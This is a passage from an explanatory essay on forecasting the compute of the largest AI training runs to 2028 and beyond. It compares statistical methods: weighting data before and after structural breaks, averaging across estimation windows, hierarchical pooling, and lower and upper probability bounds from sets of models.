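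Using an entire site for so long would have some precedent. Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to about 72 days of all of Colossus at the same utilisation. A run of 8.6 months would be 3.6 times as long, and the planned site is more than 18 times as powerful as Colossus. But a company that kept half its largest site for customers and experiments would reach only $1.7\times10^{28}$ FLOP.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers could probably carry out a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030, with electricity likely to be the first constraint. Reaching that from the 2025 record would take growth of 3.3x a year. Pilz and colleagues extend their own trends to a machine in June 2030 with $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP per second, which would cost $200 billion, draw as much power as nine nuclear reactors, and perform about $1.8\times10^{29}$ FLOP in 8.6 months. Both estimates start from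 hardware and power instead of the record series, though they still depend on past trends, and both are close to the lowest row of the table. The forecast from all years, $1.3\times10^{30}$ FLOP, is more than Epoch thought a single campus could support, but it is within Epoch's range for training spread across many sites, which extends to $2\times10^{30}$ FLOP.

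## Decide how much weight earlier years get

A forecaster who has concluded that 2013–2016 differed from later years can still use data from those years. Including the four extra years reduces the variance of the estimated growth rate, but biases it towards a rate that may no longer apply. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break often gives better forecasts than the usual practice of using only the data since then, especially if the break was small or recent.

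### When pooling beats the recent years alone

Suppose yearly increments average $\mu_1$ for $n_1$ years and $\mu_2$ for the next $n_2$ years, and scatter independently around both averages with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecaster wants to know $\mu_2$. She can average the recent years alone, which has no bias, or all $n = n_1 + n_2$ years, which is off by a share $n_1/n$ of the difference $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

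$$\text{recent years: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n_2}, \qquad \text{all years: } \left(\frac{n_1}{n}\right)^2 \Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The second is smaller than the first only if

$$\Delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the square of the standard error of the observed difference. So pooling all the years gives a better estimate of recent growth only if the true difference is smaller than one standard error.

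Splitting the record series after 2016 gives average annual increments of 1.01 orders of magnitude for the first four years and 0.54 for the last nine, a difference of 0.47. The variance within the two periods is about 0.38, which puts the threshold at $\sqrt{0.38 \times (1/4 + 1/9)} = 0.37$ orders of magnitude a year. If the observed difference is the true one, pooling all the years gives, on average, a less accurate estimate of recent growth than using the last nine alone.

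She would not have caught this with a significance test, because at the 5% level the test rejects equal growth only if the observed difference exceeds 0.82. Someone who pools whenever the difference is not significant is therefore using a threshold more than twice as high as the one that minimises her error.

But the rule applies to the true difference, and noise tends to make observed differences too large. On average, the square of the observed difference exceeds $\Delta^2$ by the squared standard error, which is 0.14 here. Subtracting that from $0.47^2 = 0.22$ leaves 0.08, which corresponds to a true difference of 0.29, below the threshold. Choosing 2016 after looking at the data exaggerates the difference further. So on this evidence the case for pooling is slightly better than it appears from the raw comparison. The choice matters little either way. The growth rate is typically off by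 0.22 with all years and 0.21 with recent years if the true difference is 0.47, and by 0.17 and 0.21 if there is no difference.

One reason to favour the recent years in the record series is that the early increments were more scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.84 compared with 0.51 later. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are worth less when they are noisier. If this difference in spread is real, averaging all years is slightly less accurate than averaging only the last nine, even if growth never changed.

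The other possibility is that yearly surprises fade instead of accumulating, in which case trend lines estimate growth rates more precisely. The same rule then applies to the difference between the two slopes and the standard error of that difference. The slopes for 2012–2016 and 2017–2025 differ by 0.41 orders of magnitude a year, more than three times the threshold of about 0.12. A forecaster who believes that surprises fade should therefore rely mostly on the later line, while the decision is close for one who believes that they accumulate.

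### Giving early years a fraction of the weight

She doesn't have to choose between full weight and none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the weights that minimise the mean squared error when the date and size of the break are known. All years within a period get the same weight, and the ratio between the periods is

$$\frac{\text{weight of an early year}}{\text{weight of a later year}} = \frac{1}{1 + n_1\Delta^2/\sigma^2}.$$

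For the record series, with $\Delta = 0.47$, an early year gets 0.30 times the weight of a later one. Together the four early years get 12% of the total weight, compared with 31% under pooling. The estimated growth rate is 4.0x a year, between the 4.85x for all years and the 3.5x for the last nine.

Optimal weights have the largest advantage over dropping the old data when the break is small. In one example with 100 observations, the average shifts after the 95th. If it shifts by half the standard deviation of the noise, the optimal weights reduce the mean squared forecast error by 10% compared with equal weights, while dropping the old data reduces it by only 3%. If it shifts by two standard deviations, both reduce it by 74%.

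In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the break, and a bad estimate can easily reduce accuracy more than the weights improve it. When Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries, methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. The largest improvements came from weights averaged over all possible break dates. They also found that an accurate date generally matters more than an accurate estimate of the break's size.

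With several breaks, the best weighting doesn't always give the latest period the most weight per year. The record grew faster in 2013–2016 than it has since 2020, and more slowly in 2017–2019, so including some years from both earlier periods can reduce noise while their biases partly cancel. Three or four years in each period are too few to rely on this cancellation.

### Choosing a window

A simpler approach is to select a start date and give equal weight to every year after it. Pesaran and Timmermann let past forecasting performance determine the start date, using cross-validation:

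1. Set aside the last few years for testing.
2. For each possible start date, forecast each test year from the average of the increments between that start date and the year before.
3. Choose the start date with the smallest average squared error, and use all the data from then on for the real forecast.

For the record series, the best start date when testing on the last three years is 2013, which keeps all the data and gives a growth rate of 4.85x. When testing on the last four years, it is 2015, which gives 3.7x. At these rates, the forecasts for the end of 2028 are $5.7\times10^{28}$ and $2.5\times10^{28}$ FLOP. One extra test year changes the forecast by more than a factor of two because the two start dates score almost equally, with average squared errors of 0.338 for 2013 and 0.334 for 2015 in the four-year test.

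Pesaran and Timmermann tested their methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, and no method was always best. Estimating the date of the break first worked better when the break was large, while not estimating it worked better when the break was small. Thirteen increments are far fewer observations than any of these simulations used.

Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, take the opposite default and keep the longest window unless it does significantly worse than a shorter one on the shorter window's own data. Applied to the record series, their rule keeps all 13 years, because the 13-year average is within one standard error of the average over every shorter window of at least three years. But they designed the method for long financial series, and their theory guarantees only that it will reject a window that crosses a large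 enough break, which would have to be enormous in a series this short.

### Averaging over windows and discounting

Since the data can't identify the best window, the forecaster can use all of them. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick make a forecast from each window and take the simple average. For the record series, windows covering the last 3 to the last 13 years give growth rates between 3.5x and 5.7x, and the average is 4.3x. This method gives recent years more weight without requiring a break date. The last three years are in every window and get 15% of the weight each, while 2013 is in only one window and gets 0.7%.

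Pesaran and Pick found that, for all but the smallest breaks, averaging forecasts across windows beats using a single window containing all the data. In simulations with 100 observations, averaging also beat using only the data after an estimated break when the break was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. The apparent break of 2016 is about 0.76 standard deviations. For breaks of about that size, using only the data after the break would have given a better forecast than averaging if the date had been known, but errors in estimating the date made averaging better.

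More elaborate averages give more weight to windows with better past forecasts. This barely changes the result here, because all the windows did about equally well. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) discusses the common finding that simple averages beat such schemes, partly because the estimated weights are noisy. It also warns that adding a poor forecast can make a simple average worse. Windows of one and two years are obvious candidates for poor forecasts, but adding them only raises the estimate from 4.3x to 4.5x.

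Exponential discounting instead reduces a year's weight by a constant factor $\gamma$ for each year of age:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_a \gamma^a x_a}{\sum_a \gamma^a},$$

where $x_a$ is the increment from $a$ years before 2025. This suits growth that drifts a little every year better than growth that changes suddenly. In a long series, the best $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma}},$$

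where $\sigma_v$ is the typical yearly drift in the underlying growth rate. With the record's scatter, $\gamma = 0.9$ is right if growth drifts by about 0.07 orders of magnitude a year, and $\gamma = 0.8$ if it drifts by 0.14. So choosing a discount factor amounts to making a claim about how unstable growth is.

Pesaran and Pick warn that the results depend heavily on $\gamma$. In the current record series, every value from 0.7 to 0.95 gives between 4.5x and 4.7x, but this stability is misleading. The weights favour 2025, when the record grew tenfold, and this offsets the smaller weight on the fast early years. Adding 2026 as a year without growth would lower the estimate with $\gamma = 0.8$ from 4.5x to 3.3x, but the plain average only from 4.85x to 4.3x.

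The next table compares the methods. Its last two columns give the typical error in the estimated growth rate, in orders of magnitude a year, assuming independent increments with variance 0.38.

| Method | Growth per year | End of 2028 (FLOP) | Error if growth never changed | Error if it fell by 0.47 after 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 4.85x | $5.7\times10^{28}$ | 0.17 | 0.22 |
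| 2017–2025 only | 3.5x | $2.1\times10^{28}$ | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Optimal weights for a fall of 0.47 | 4.0x | $3.1\times10^{28}$ | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Average over windows | 4.3x | $4.0\times10^{28}$ | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Discounting, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 4.55x | $4.7\times10^{28}$ | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The errors are similar. Moderately reducing the weight of early years protects against a break in the trend with little loss of accuracy, but no weighting scheme can make 13 noisy increments very informative.

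### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model gives similar weights by describing how periods differ. Within period $j$, the increments vary around that period's growth rate $\mu_j$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The growth rates vary around a common average $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, all periods have the same growth rate and the model pools every year. If $\tau$ is very large, the model estimates each period's rate almost entirely from that period's data. Values in between give partial pooling, where the model pulls each period's estimate towards the common average, most strongly for periods with few years.

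With two periods and no prior opinion about $m$, the early period's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/n_2}{\sigma^2/n_1 + \sigma^2/n_2 + 2\tau^2}.$$

The optimal weights of Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich give the same expression with $\Delta^2$ in place of $2\tau^2$. The hierarchical forecaster has to judge how much growth rates typically differ between periods, but she doesn't need to know how much growth changed in 2016.

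That view greatly affects the estimated growth rate of the current period, which the table shows for different values of $\tau$. One version splits the data into two periods at the end of 2016. The other uses the four periods suggested by the causes of growth (2013–2016, 2017–2019, 2020–2024 and 2025 onwards).

| $\tau$ | Two periods: growth | Two periods: end of 2028 | Four periods: growth | Four periods: end of 2028 |
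|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all years alike) | 4.85x | $5.7\times10^{28}$ | 4.85x | $5.7\times10^{28}$ |
| 0.1 | 4.7x | $5.0\times10^{28}$ | 5.0x | $6.1\times10^{28}$ |
| 0.3 | 4.0x | $3.3\times10^{28}$ | 5.7x | $9.2\times10^{28}$ |
| 1 | 3.6x | $2.3\times10^{28}$ | 8.4x | $3.0\times10^{29}$ |
| no pooling | 3.5x | $2.1\times10^{28}$ | 10x | $5.0\times10^{29}$ |

A larger $\tau$ lowers the forecast when the data are split into two periods and raises it when they are split into four. With four periods, the current one covers only 2025, when compute grew tenfold, so a forecast based on that period alone is 10x a year.

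A forecaster would normally give $\tau$ a prior distribution and update it with the data. Two periods provide only one difference between growth rates, which is hardly enough to learn how much such differences vary. The observed difference is equally probable under $\tau = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, and only about twice as probable under either as under $\tau = 1$, so her posterior will be close to whatever prior she chose. Data from four periods favour 0.1 over 1 by about 8 to 1, but still can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.3.

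The prior for the spread between periods can matter even with much more data. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, fitted a hierarchical model to 50 years of monthly interest rates on US Treasury bills and found seven periods. Their results held up under most changes to the priors, but when they set the prior for the spread too low, the estimates for the separate periods clustered around the common average.

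Evidence from outside the record series can help to choose $\tau$. A value of 0.1 means that a period's growth typically differs from the common rate by a factor of 1.26, and 0.3 means a factor of 2. If training runs stopped getting longer, that alone would reduce growth by a factor of 1.4, or 0.15 orders of magnitude. A $\tau$ much below 0.1 is therefore hard to defend, while $\tau = 1$ would make tenfold differences in annual growth ordinary.

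### Allowing for a break before 2028

All the weighting methods so far estimate the current growth rate and assume it will last until the target date. Pesaran and Timmermann state this assumption explicitly, as do Pesaran and Pick. But forecasters use these methods because growth has changed before, and it can change again by 2028.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's model gives the current period some probability of ending at each step of the forecast. When it ends, the model draws the new period's parameters from the same distribution that produced the earlier periods' parameters. The forecast averages over the possible paths, weighting each by its probability.

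With their uninformative prior, a period that has lasted $n$ years has an expected probability of $(n + 0.5)/(n + 2)$ of continuing for another year. If the current period began in 2017, the chance of a break is 14% each year. If it began in 2025, the chance is 50%, which mostly reflects the prior.

If the forecaster assumes a 15% chance of a break each year, the chance of at least one break is 39% by the end of 2028 and 56% by the end of 2030. Suppose also that the growth rate after a break is drawn from a bell curve centred on the current rate, with a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude. That spread is about the same as the two-period model gives for a new period when $\tau = 0.3$.

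She starts from the line fitted to 2017–2025 and assumes surprises fade. Without new breaks, the central forecast for 2028 is $2.8\times10^{28}$ FLOP, with a 90% interval from $5.6\times10^{27}$ to $1.4\times10^{29}$, a factor of 5 either way. Including the 15% break probability widens the interval to about $2.4\times10^{27}$ to $3.3\times10^{29}$, a factor of 12 either way. The central forecast stays the same because she assumed faster and slower growth are equally likely.

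If surprises accumulate from year to year, the same probability of a break widens the interval by only about a tenth on the logarithmic scale, because three years of scatter have already made it wide. Future breaks therefore matter most when the interval was narrow to begin with. They also matter more at longer horizons, because a new growth rate has more years to compound.

Some evidence suggests that allowing for breaks improves forecasts. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann used data up to December 1997 to forecast Treasury bill rates for each of the next 60 months. Their model, which allows for breaks, had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to all the data, 2.00 for one fitted to the last five years and 2.04 for one that gave older data less weight. But all 60 forecasts start from the same month, so this is closer to one success than to 60.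 Interest rates also fell sharply after 2000, which favored a model that expected breaks.

Some future changes are too predictable to treat as random. Training runs are expected to stop getting longer, for example, so the forecaster should build that into the forecast directly and use random breaks only for changes she can't foresee. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann suggest an intermediate approach, in which the probability of a break depends on outside variables. For training compute, these could include lead times for data centres or the share of a laboratory's chips already committed to its largest run.

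### Periods as draws from one population

The hierarchical model assumes that the periods are exchangeable with one another and that the next period comes from the same population as the past ones. It no longer requires 2014 and 2024 to be exchangeable.

Neither assumption is obviously true of training compute. Growth came first from spare capacity, then from dedicated clusters and later from outside lenders, so the periods would make little sense in a different order. If developers use the easiest sources of growth first, growth should tend to slow in later periods, and a model that draws each rate from the same population would overestimate future growth. The four periods' growth rates show no such decline, but the last rate comes from a single year.

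The population is also very poorly known. Even if the forecaster knew that $\tau$ was 0.3, the two-period model would give a 90% range of 1.2x to 26x a year for a new period's growth rate. Something unprecedented, such as long safety pauses, could take growth outside even that range.

A defender of these models can reply that every forecast from past data assumes some similarity, and that fitting one line to all the years assumes more than treating the periods as exchangeable does.

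This is correct, and it is a good reason to prefer partial pooling to the extremes. But it doesn't help the forecaster choose $\tau$, the break probability or the dates that divide the periods, and the record series provides little evidence about any of them. Central forecasts for 2028 range from $3.3\times10^{28}$ to $9.2\times10^{28}$ FLOP across values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and the two ways of dividing the years.

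## Calculate bounds from a set of probability models

The record series and the causes of growth leave a forecaster with several growth rates she can't rule out. She can keep them all as a set of probability models and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give. For example, the pooled trend of 4.85x a year gives a 76% probability that the record will reach $10^{28}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from $5\times10^{26}$ at the end of 2025. Growth rates from 2.5x to 6.9x a year give probabilities from 46% to 87%, and replacing the bell curve with a more realistic shape lowers the bottom of that range to 34%.

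### Lower and upper probabilities

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models and $A$ an event. The lower and upper probabilities are

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}} P(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{M}} P(A).$$

The model that makes $A$ most likely also makes not $A$ least likely, so $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$. The lower probabilities of $A$ and not $A$ can add up to less than 1. If the bounds on the probability that the record reaches a given level are 46% and 87%, the lower probability is 46% that it does and 13% that it doesn't. The forecaster doesn't assign the remaining 41% to either outcome.

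*Exchangeable lower previsions* (De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2009) explains the bounds as prices. If a ticket pays \$100 when the record reaches $10^{28}$ FLOP, the forecaster will buy it for anything under \$46 and sell it for anything over \$87, but at prices in between she may do neither. De Finetti's theory requires her to name a single price at which she would both buy and sell.

To update on new evidence, she applies Bayes' rule to each model separately and takes the lowest and highest results as her new bounds. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2019) describes this method. In the earlier toy example, the long-run share of fast years was either 80% or 40%. Suppose she allows any prior weight from 0.2 to 0.8 on the 80% share. Her probability that next year is fast then ranges from 48% to 72%. After three fast years, it ranges from 67% to 79%. The range is half as wide, even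 though she never chose a single weight.

Adding weighted averages of the models to the set doesn't change the bounds, because an average lies between the lowest and highest values averaged. Two forecasters with different sets can therefore report the same bounds.

### One unknown probability, or none

Statisticians disagree about what such a range means. In robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger did much to develop, the forecaster has one true prior but can't state it exactly. She repeats the calculation with every prior that might be the true one, and the range shows how much her answer depends on which she uses. On this interpretation, "46% to 87%" means that her probability is a single number somewhere in the range, which she might find with more thought.

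In imprecise probability, the set of models is itself the forecaster's state of belief. Peter Walley gave this theory its first systematic treatment in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The forecaster has no single probability within the range, and thinking harder without new evidence need not narrow the range. Bradley recounts a metaphor in which each model is a member of a committee. The forecaster has a definite belief only where all members agree, for example that the probability exceeds 45%.

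Both schools can use the same arithmetic, because any lower probability that meets the theory's consistency conditions is the minimum over some set of ordinary probabilities. But the second school needs extra assumptions to reach the same set. *Imprecise Bernoulli processes* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2012) compares the two for repeated yes-or-no trials. A forecaster who believes in one unknown probability varies it over an interval. If she doesn't believe in one, she can get the same bounds by assuming that the trials are exchangeable and that the results of some would not change her beliefs about the others. The second assumption becomes a problem when she wants to learn from data.

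### A range of growth rates

The simplest set contains one model for each growth rate in a range. Reaching $10^{28}$ FLOP takes 20-fold growth in three years, or 1.30 orders of magnitude. If yearly increments are independent and follow a bell curve with mean $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability is

$$P_b = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3b - 1.30}{\sigma\sqrt{3}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. With $b = 0.686$ (4.85x a year) and $\sigma = 0.63$, the fraction is $0.756/1.091 = 0.69$ and the probability is 76%.

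The forecaster uses a probability distribution for the scatter from year to year, because that scatter is variability. She doesn't know the growth rate, so she gives it a range without assigning probabilities to the values inside. The range here runs from 2.5x, the recent growth in the computing power of new AI chips, to 6.9x, which the pooled rate would become if developers also raised the largest run's share of their chips by 1.4x a year.

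| Growth per year | Bell curve, $\sigma = 0.63$ | Bell curve, $\sigma = 0.4$ | No negative growth, $\sigma = 0.63$ | No negative growth, $\sigma = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 46% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| 3.5x | 62% | 68% | 54% | 64% |
| 4.85x | 76% | 86% | 73% | 87% |
| 6.9x | 87% | 96% | 89% | 98% |

The first column of probabilities probably uses too much scatter, because quiet years and jumps in the record tend to offset each other. If increments were independent with $\sigma = 0.63$, three-year totals would have a standard deviation of 1.09 orders of magnitude. The totals for the 11 overlapping three-year stretches since 2012 have a standard deviation of only 0.72, which corresponds to a yearly $\sigma$ of about 0.4. The record grew 17-fold in one of those stretches (2017–2019) and more than 20-fold in the other ten. But only four three-year stretches fit into the series without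 overlapping, so the smaller $\sigma$ is uncertain.

The bell curve also allows the record to fall. At 2.5x a year with $\sigma = 0.63$, it gives a 14% chance that the record at the end of 2028 will be below today's. Setting negative increments to zero would prevent this but raise average growth from 2.5x to 3.2x a year, so the last two columns use a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve for quantities that can't be negative. Its mean and spread for the three-year total are the same as the bell curve's.

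The skew matters most when growth is slow. If growth averages 2.5x a year but cannot be negative, occasional large jumps account for much of the average, so a typical three-year total is below average. This lowers the probability of reaching $10^{28}$ FLOP from 46% to 34%. At the pooled rate, the shape makes little difference. The probability is 76% with the bell curve, 73% with the gamma distribution, and 75% when three past increments are drawn at random with repeats allowed.

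### What moves each bound

The lower bound depends mainly on the slowest growth rate in the set. With the bell curve and $\sigma = 0.63$, changing that rate from 2.5x to 2x a year lowers the bound from 46% to 36%, and changing it to 3x raises the bound to 55%. At 2.5x, the amount of scatter has little effect because the rate is close to the 2.7x a year that 20-fold growth requires, and at 2.7x the bell curve gives 50% for any $\sigma$.

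The upper bound depends on both the scatter and the fastest rate. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.4 raises the bound from 87% to 96%. Raising the fastest rate to 10x a year, the growth in 2025 alone, changes the bound to 94%, while lowering the rate to 5.7x, the average since the end of 2022, changes it to 81%.

An error in the latest record matters less than either. If the latest record were Grok 3's $3.5\times10^{26}$ FLOP instead of Grok 4's figure, the bounds would be 41% and 83%.

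For some questions, a bound comes from a growth rate inside the range rather than at either end. The probability that the record finishes between $10^{28}$ and $10^{29}$ FLOP is 31% at 2.5x a year and 29% at 6.9x, but it peaks at 35% at 4.0x. Very slow growth makes the record more likely to finish below that interval, and very fast growth makes it more likely to finish above it. A forecaster therefore has to search the whole range for questions like this.

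If 2026 passes without a new record, only two years remain in every model for the same 20-fold growth. The bounds then fall to 29% and 66%, and the pooled rate gives 53%, but the range of growth rates is still 2.5x to 6.9x.

### A share of probability that may go anywhere

Another method starts from one model, $P_0$, and assumes that it describes only part of what could happen. The remaining share of probability, $\varepsilon$, may go to any outcomes at all:

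$$P = (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon Q, \qquad Q \text{ arbitrary}.$$

Statisticians call this $\varepsilon$-contamination. The lowest probability of an event comes from a $Q$ that makes the event impossible, and the highest from a $Q$ that makes it certain, so the bounds are

$$\underline{P}(A) = (1-\varepsilon)P_0(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = (1-\varepsilon)P_0(A) + \varepsilon.$$

With the pooled 76% and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bounds are 68% and 78%. Doubling $\varepsilon$ gives 60% and 80%. The bounds extend further down than up because the pooled probability is closer to 100% than to 0%.

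This method suits events outside the growth model. For example, developers might stop publishing anything from which researchers could estimate compute, and the published record would then not rise however large training runs became. The forecaster has to specify what period $\varepsilon$ covers. If each year independently has a 10% chance of being disrupted, then 27% of three-year paths contain at least one disruption, and the bounds are 55% and 82%. She can raise the lower bound to 68%, because a disrupted year at worst adds nothing to the record, and growth in the other years may still take it past $10^{28}$ FLOP.

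Past data can also determine $\varepsilon$. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman's (2014) lecture on learning from samples, *inference*, adds $s$ imaginary observations to $N$ real ones and lets the imaginary ones take any values, which gives $\varepsilon = s/(N+s)$. Seven of the 13 years in the record series were fast, meaning growth above half an order of magnitude. With $s = 1$, the probability that the next year is fast is between 7/14 (50%) and 8/14 (57%). With $s = 5$, it is between 39% and 67%. After another 13 years with the same share of fast ones, the range for $s = 5$ would narrow to between 45% and 61%.

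With $s = 1$, the bounds also follow from ranks alone. Suppose the next increment is equally likely to fall into any of the 14 gaps left by the 13 past values. Seven gaps lie entirely above the threshold for a fast year and one contains it, so the probability of a fast year is between 7/14 and 8/14. But choosing a larger $s$ only expresses a preference for more caution, and the data can't be used to determine how large it should be.

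Combining the two methods, with a range of 2.5x to 6.9x and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, gives bounds of 41% and 88%, only slightly wider than those from the range alone. Contaminating a single model gives much narrower bounds than the range does because it keeps 90% of the probability on the pooled trend.

### A limit on departures from past growth

The economists Manski and Pepper (2018) took another approach in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, where they examined laws that let people carry guns in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Researchers often estimate a law's effect by comparing a state that passed it with one that didn't, assuming that crime would otherwise have followed parallel trends in both. Manski and Pepper assumed only that the trends could not differ by more than a stated amount.

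Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, turned this idea into general rules. Let $\delta_t$ be the departure from parallel trends at time $t$, with the law taking effect after time 0. One rule limits future changes in $\delta$ to a multiple $\bar M$ of the largest past change:

$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar M \cdot \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

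A forecaster of training compute can adapt it by asking how far future growth may depart from recent growth, compared with how much growth has changed before. The record grew 10.2x a year up to 2016 and 3.5x afterwards, a change of 0.47 orders of magnitude a year. With $b_0$ as the later rate, the rule becomes

$$|b - b_0| \le \bar M \times 0.47, \qquad b_0 = 0.54.$$

The next table gives the results for the $10^{28}$ FLOP question, using the bell curve with $\sigma = 0.63$.

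| $\bar M$ | Growth per year | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5x | 62% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 2.7x to 4.6x | 49% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.0x to 6.0x | 36% | 83% |
| 1 | 1.2x to 10.2x | 16% | 94% |

Rambachan and Roth recommend reporting results for several values of $\bar M$, so readers can see how strong an assumption a conclusion requires. Here the $10^{28}$ claim is more likely than not in every model only up to $\bar M = 0.23$, so a repeat of even a quarter of the 2016 slowdown would leave it in doubt. By comparison, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of these methods, gives an example in which the conclusion fails only if the future departure is about twice the largest past one.

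The bounds depend heavily on how the forecaster divides the past. Splitting the series after 2018 gives growth of 4.9x and 4.8x in the two periods, so the past change is almost zero. With $\bar M = 1$, the bounds are then 74% and 76%, compared with 16% and 94% when the split is after 2016. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) notes that under this rule, if the largest past departure is zero, the future departure must also be zero. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that when small past departures are uninformative about the future, the bounds can become so narrow that they exclude the truth. A fixed limit avoids this narrowing but helps only if it is large enough.

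Forecasters also have to choose how to weight the past changes. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the rule to allow the average, or some other weighting, instead of the largest. Across the four periods suggested by the causes of growth, the largest of the three changes was 0.60 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 4), and the average was 0.40 (a factor of 2.5). One of these changes comes from a single year, and noise inflates all three. Rambachan and Roth's full method allows for such noise, so its ranges are wider when past departures are poorly measured.

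Their other main rule suits growth that changes gradually. If $a_t$ is the trend in the logarithm of the record, its slope may change by at most $M$ a year:

$$|(a_{t+1} - a_t) - (a_t - a_{t-1})| \le M.$$

Over three years the total can then differ from a straight extension by up to $M + 2M + 3M = 6M$, and over five years by up to $15M$. Starting from 3.5x a year, $M = 0.05$ gives bounds of 51% and 72% for the 2028 question. But if training runs stopped getting longer in 2027, annual growth would fall by 0.15 orders of magnitude almost at once, which $M = 0.05$ doesn't allow. With $M = 0.15$, the bounds are 30% and 87%.

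A forecaster may also know the direction of a change without knowing its size. Rambachan and Roth's framework includes restrictions on direction. If she is sure that growth can only slow from 3.5x, the upper probability is 62% under either rule and the lower probability does not change.

### Are the limits arbitrary?

A critic can object that the forecaster is still guessing. She now guesses the slowest and fastest growth rates instead of a single rate, and she has no calculation to justify including 2.5x in the set but excluding 2x. That choice changes the lower bound by ten percentage points.

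The usual reply is that a single trend is also a set, with both limits at 4.85x, and that those limits are harder to defend than 2.5x and 6.9x. This justifies having a range but not any particular one. A better answer is to report the growth rate at which the conclusion changes. With the bell curve, $10^{28}$ FLOP is more likely than not if growth averages more than 2.7x a year. With the gamma distribution and $\sigma = 0.63$, the threshold is about 3.3x. Readers can compare these thresholds with their own views about growth, and the forecaster doesn't have to defend a cut-off.

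Bounds also don't protect against an error that all the models share. Bradley recounts an experiment by Frigg and colleagues with a chaotic system and a model of it whose error over one time step was always below one in a thousand. After about eight steps, the model's runs could all put a variable in the lower half of its range when the true system always put it in the upper half. Varying the starting values did not reveal the problem, because every run used the same slightly wrong equations. Growth in training compute isn't chaotic in this way, but the 46% bound has a similar weakness. Every model behind it assumes a bell curve, which is why the bound fell to 34% when the shape changed.

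Some climate scientists call the spread of their models' results a "non-discountable envelope", meaning a range of values they can't dismiss. Bounds on training compute should be interpreted in the same limited way. The forecaster can't dismiss 46% or 87%, but a reasonable person might still choose a value outside those bounds.

### A prior over growth rates

Someone who accepts the range might still want a single number, which they can get by putting a probability distribution over it. Averaging over growth rates from 2.5x to 6.9x, all equally likely on a logarithmic scale, gives 68%. In research on the effects of laws, *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) similarly uses prior distributions for departures from parallel trends as an alternative to bounds. In an empirical Bayes approach, past data help determine the prior.

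But "equally likely" depends on what one measures. A distribution that is flat for one quantity isn't flat for another that is inversely related to it. Bradley traces this problem to Joseph Bertrand in the nineteenth century. Two other priors look just as neutral as the first, yet the answer is 72% if the forecaster uses a flat distribution for the yearly growth factor between 2.5 and 6.9, and 63% if she uses one for the doubling time over the corresponding range.

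The choice of flat prior matters less here than Bertrand's problem might suggest, since 63% to 72% is far narrower than 46% to 87%. Someone who needs a single number could reasonably use 68%. The stronger argument against relying on that number is that all three priors treat the extremes as unlikely to be right only because they lie at the ends. Oberkampf and Helton, whom Bradley quotes, make this point about engineering models with several unknown inputs. If a failure occurs only when several inputs are extreme together, flat priors make it look very improbable, even though the engineers know only the limits of each input.

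The single number also doesn't show how much evidence there is. A forecaster who knew that growth was 4.0x a year would give a probability of about 68%, and so would one who had no idea where in the range growth lay. The second forecaster's bounds would be wider.

### Sets that never learn

A very wide set has the opposite defect from a single model. In the toy example, suppose the forecaster allows every prior weight on the 80% share, including 0 and 1. A model with weight 0 is certain that the share is 40%, and a model with weight 1 is certain that it is 80%. No run of fast or slow years can change either model's forecast, so her bounds stay at 40% and 80%. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur, in *Exchangeability for sets of desirable gambles*, consider an even more extreme set, whose bounds show only which outcomes are possible. They call a person who uses it "too conservative to learn".

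The range of growth rates has this defect too. Each model in the set assigns probability 1 to its own rate, which is why a year without a new record left the range at 2.5x to 6.9x. In De Bock and de Cooman's terms, the results of some years don't change beliefs about the others, so every model in the set again treats the years as independent.

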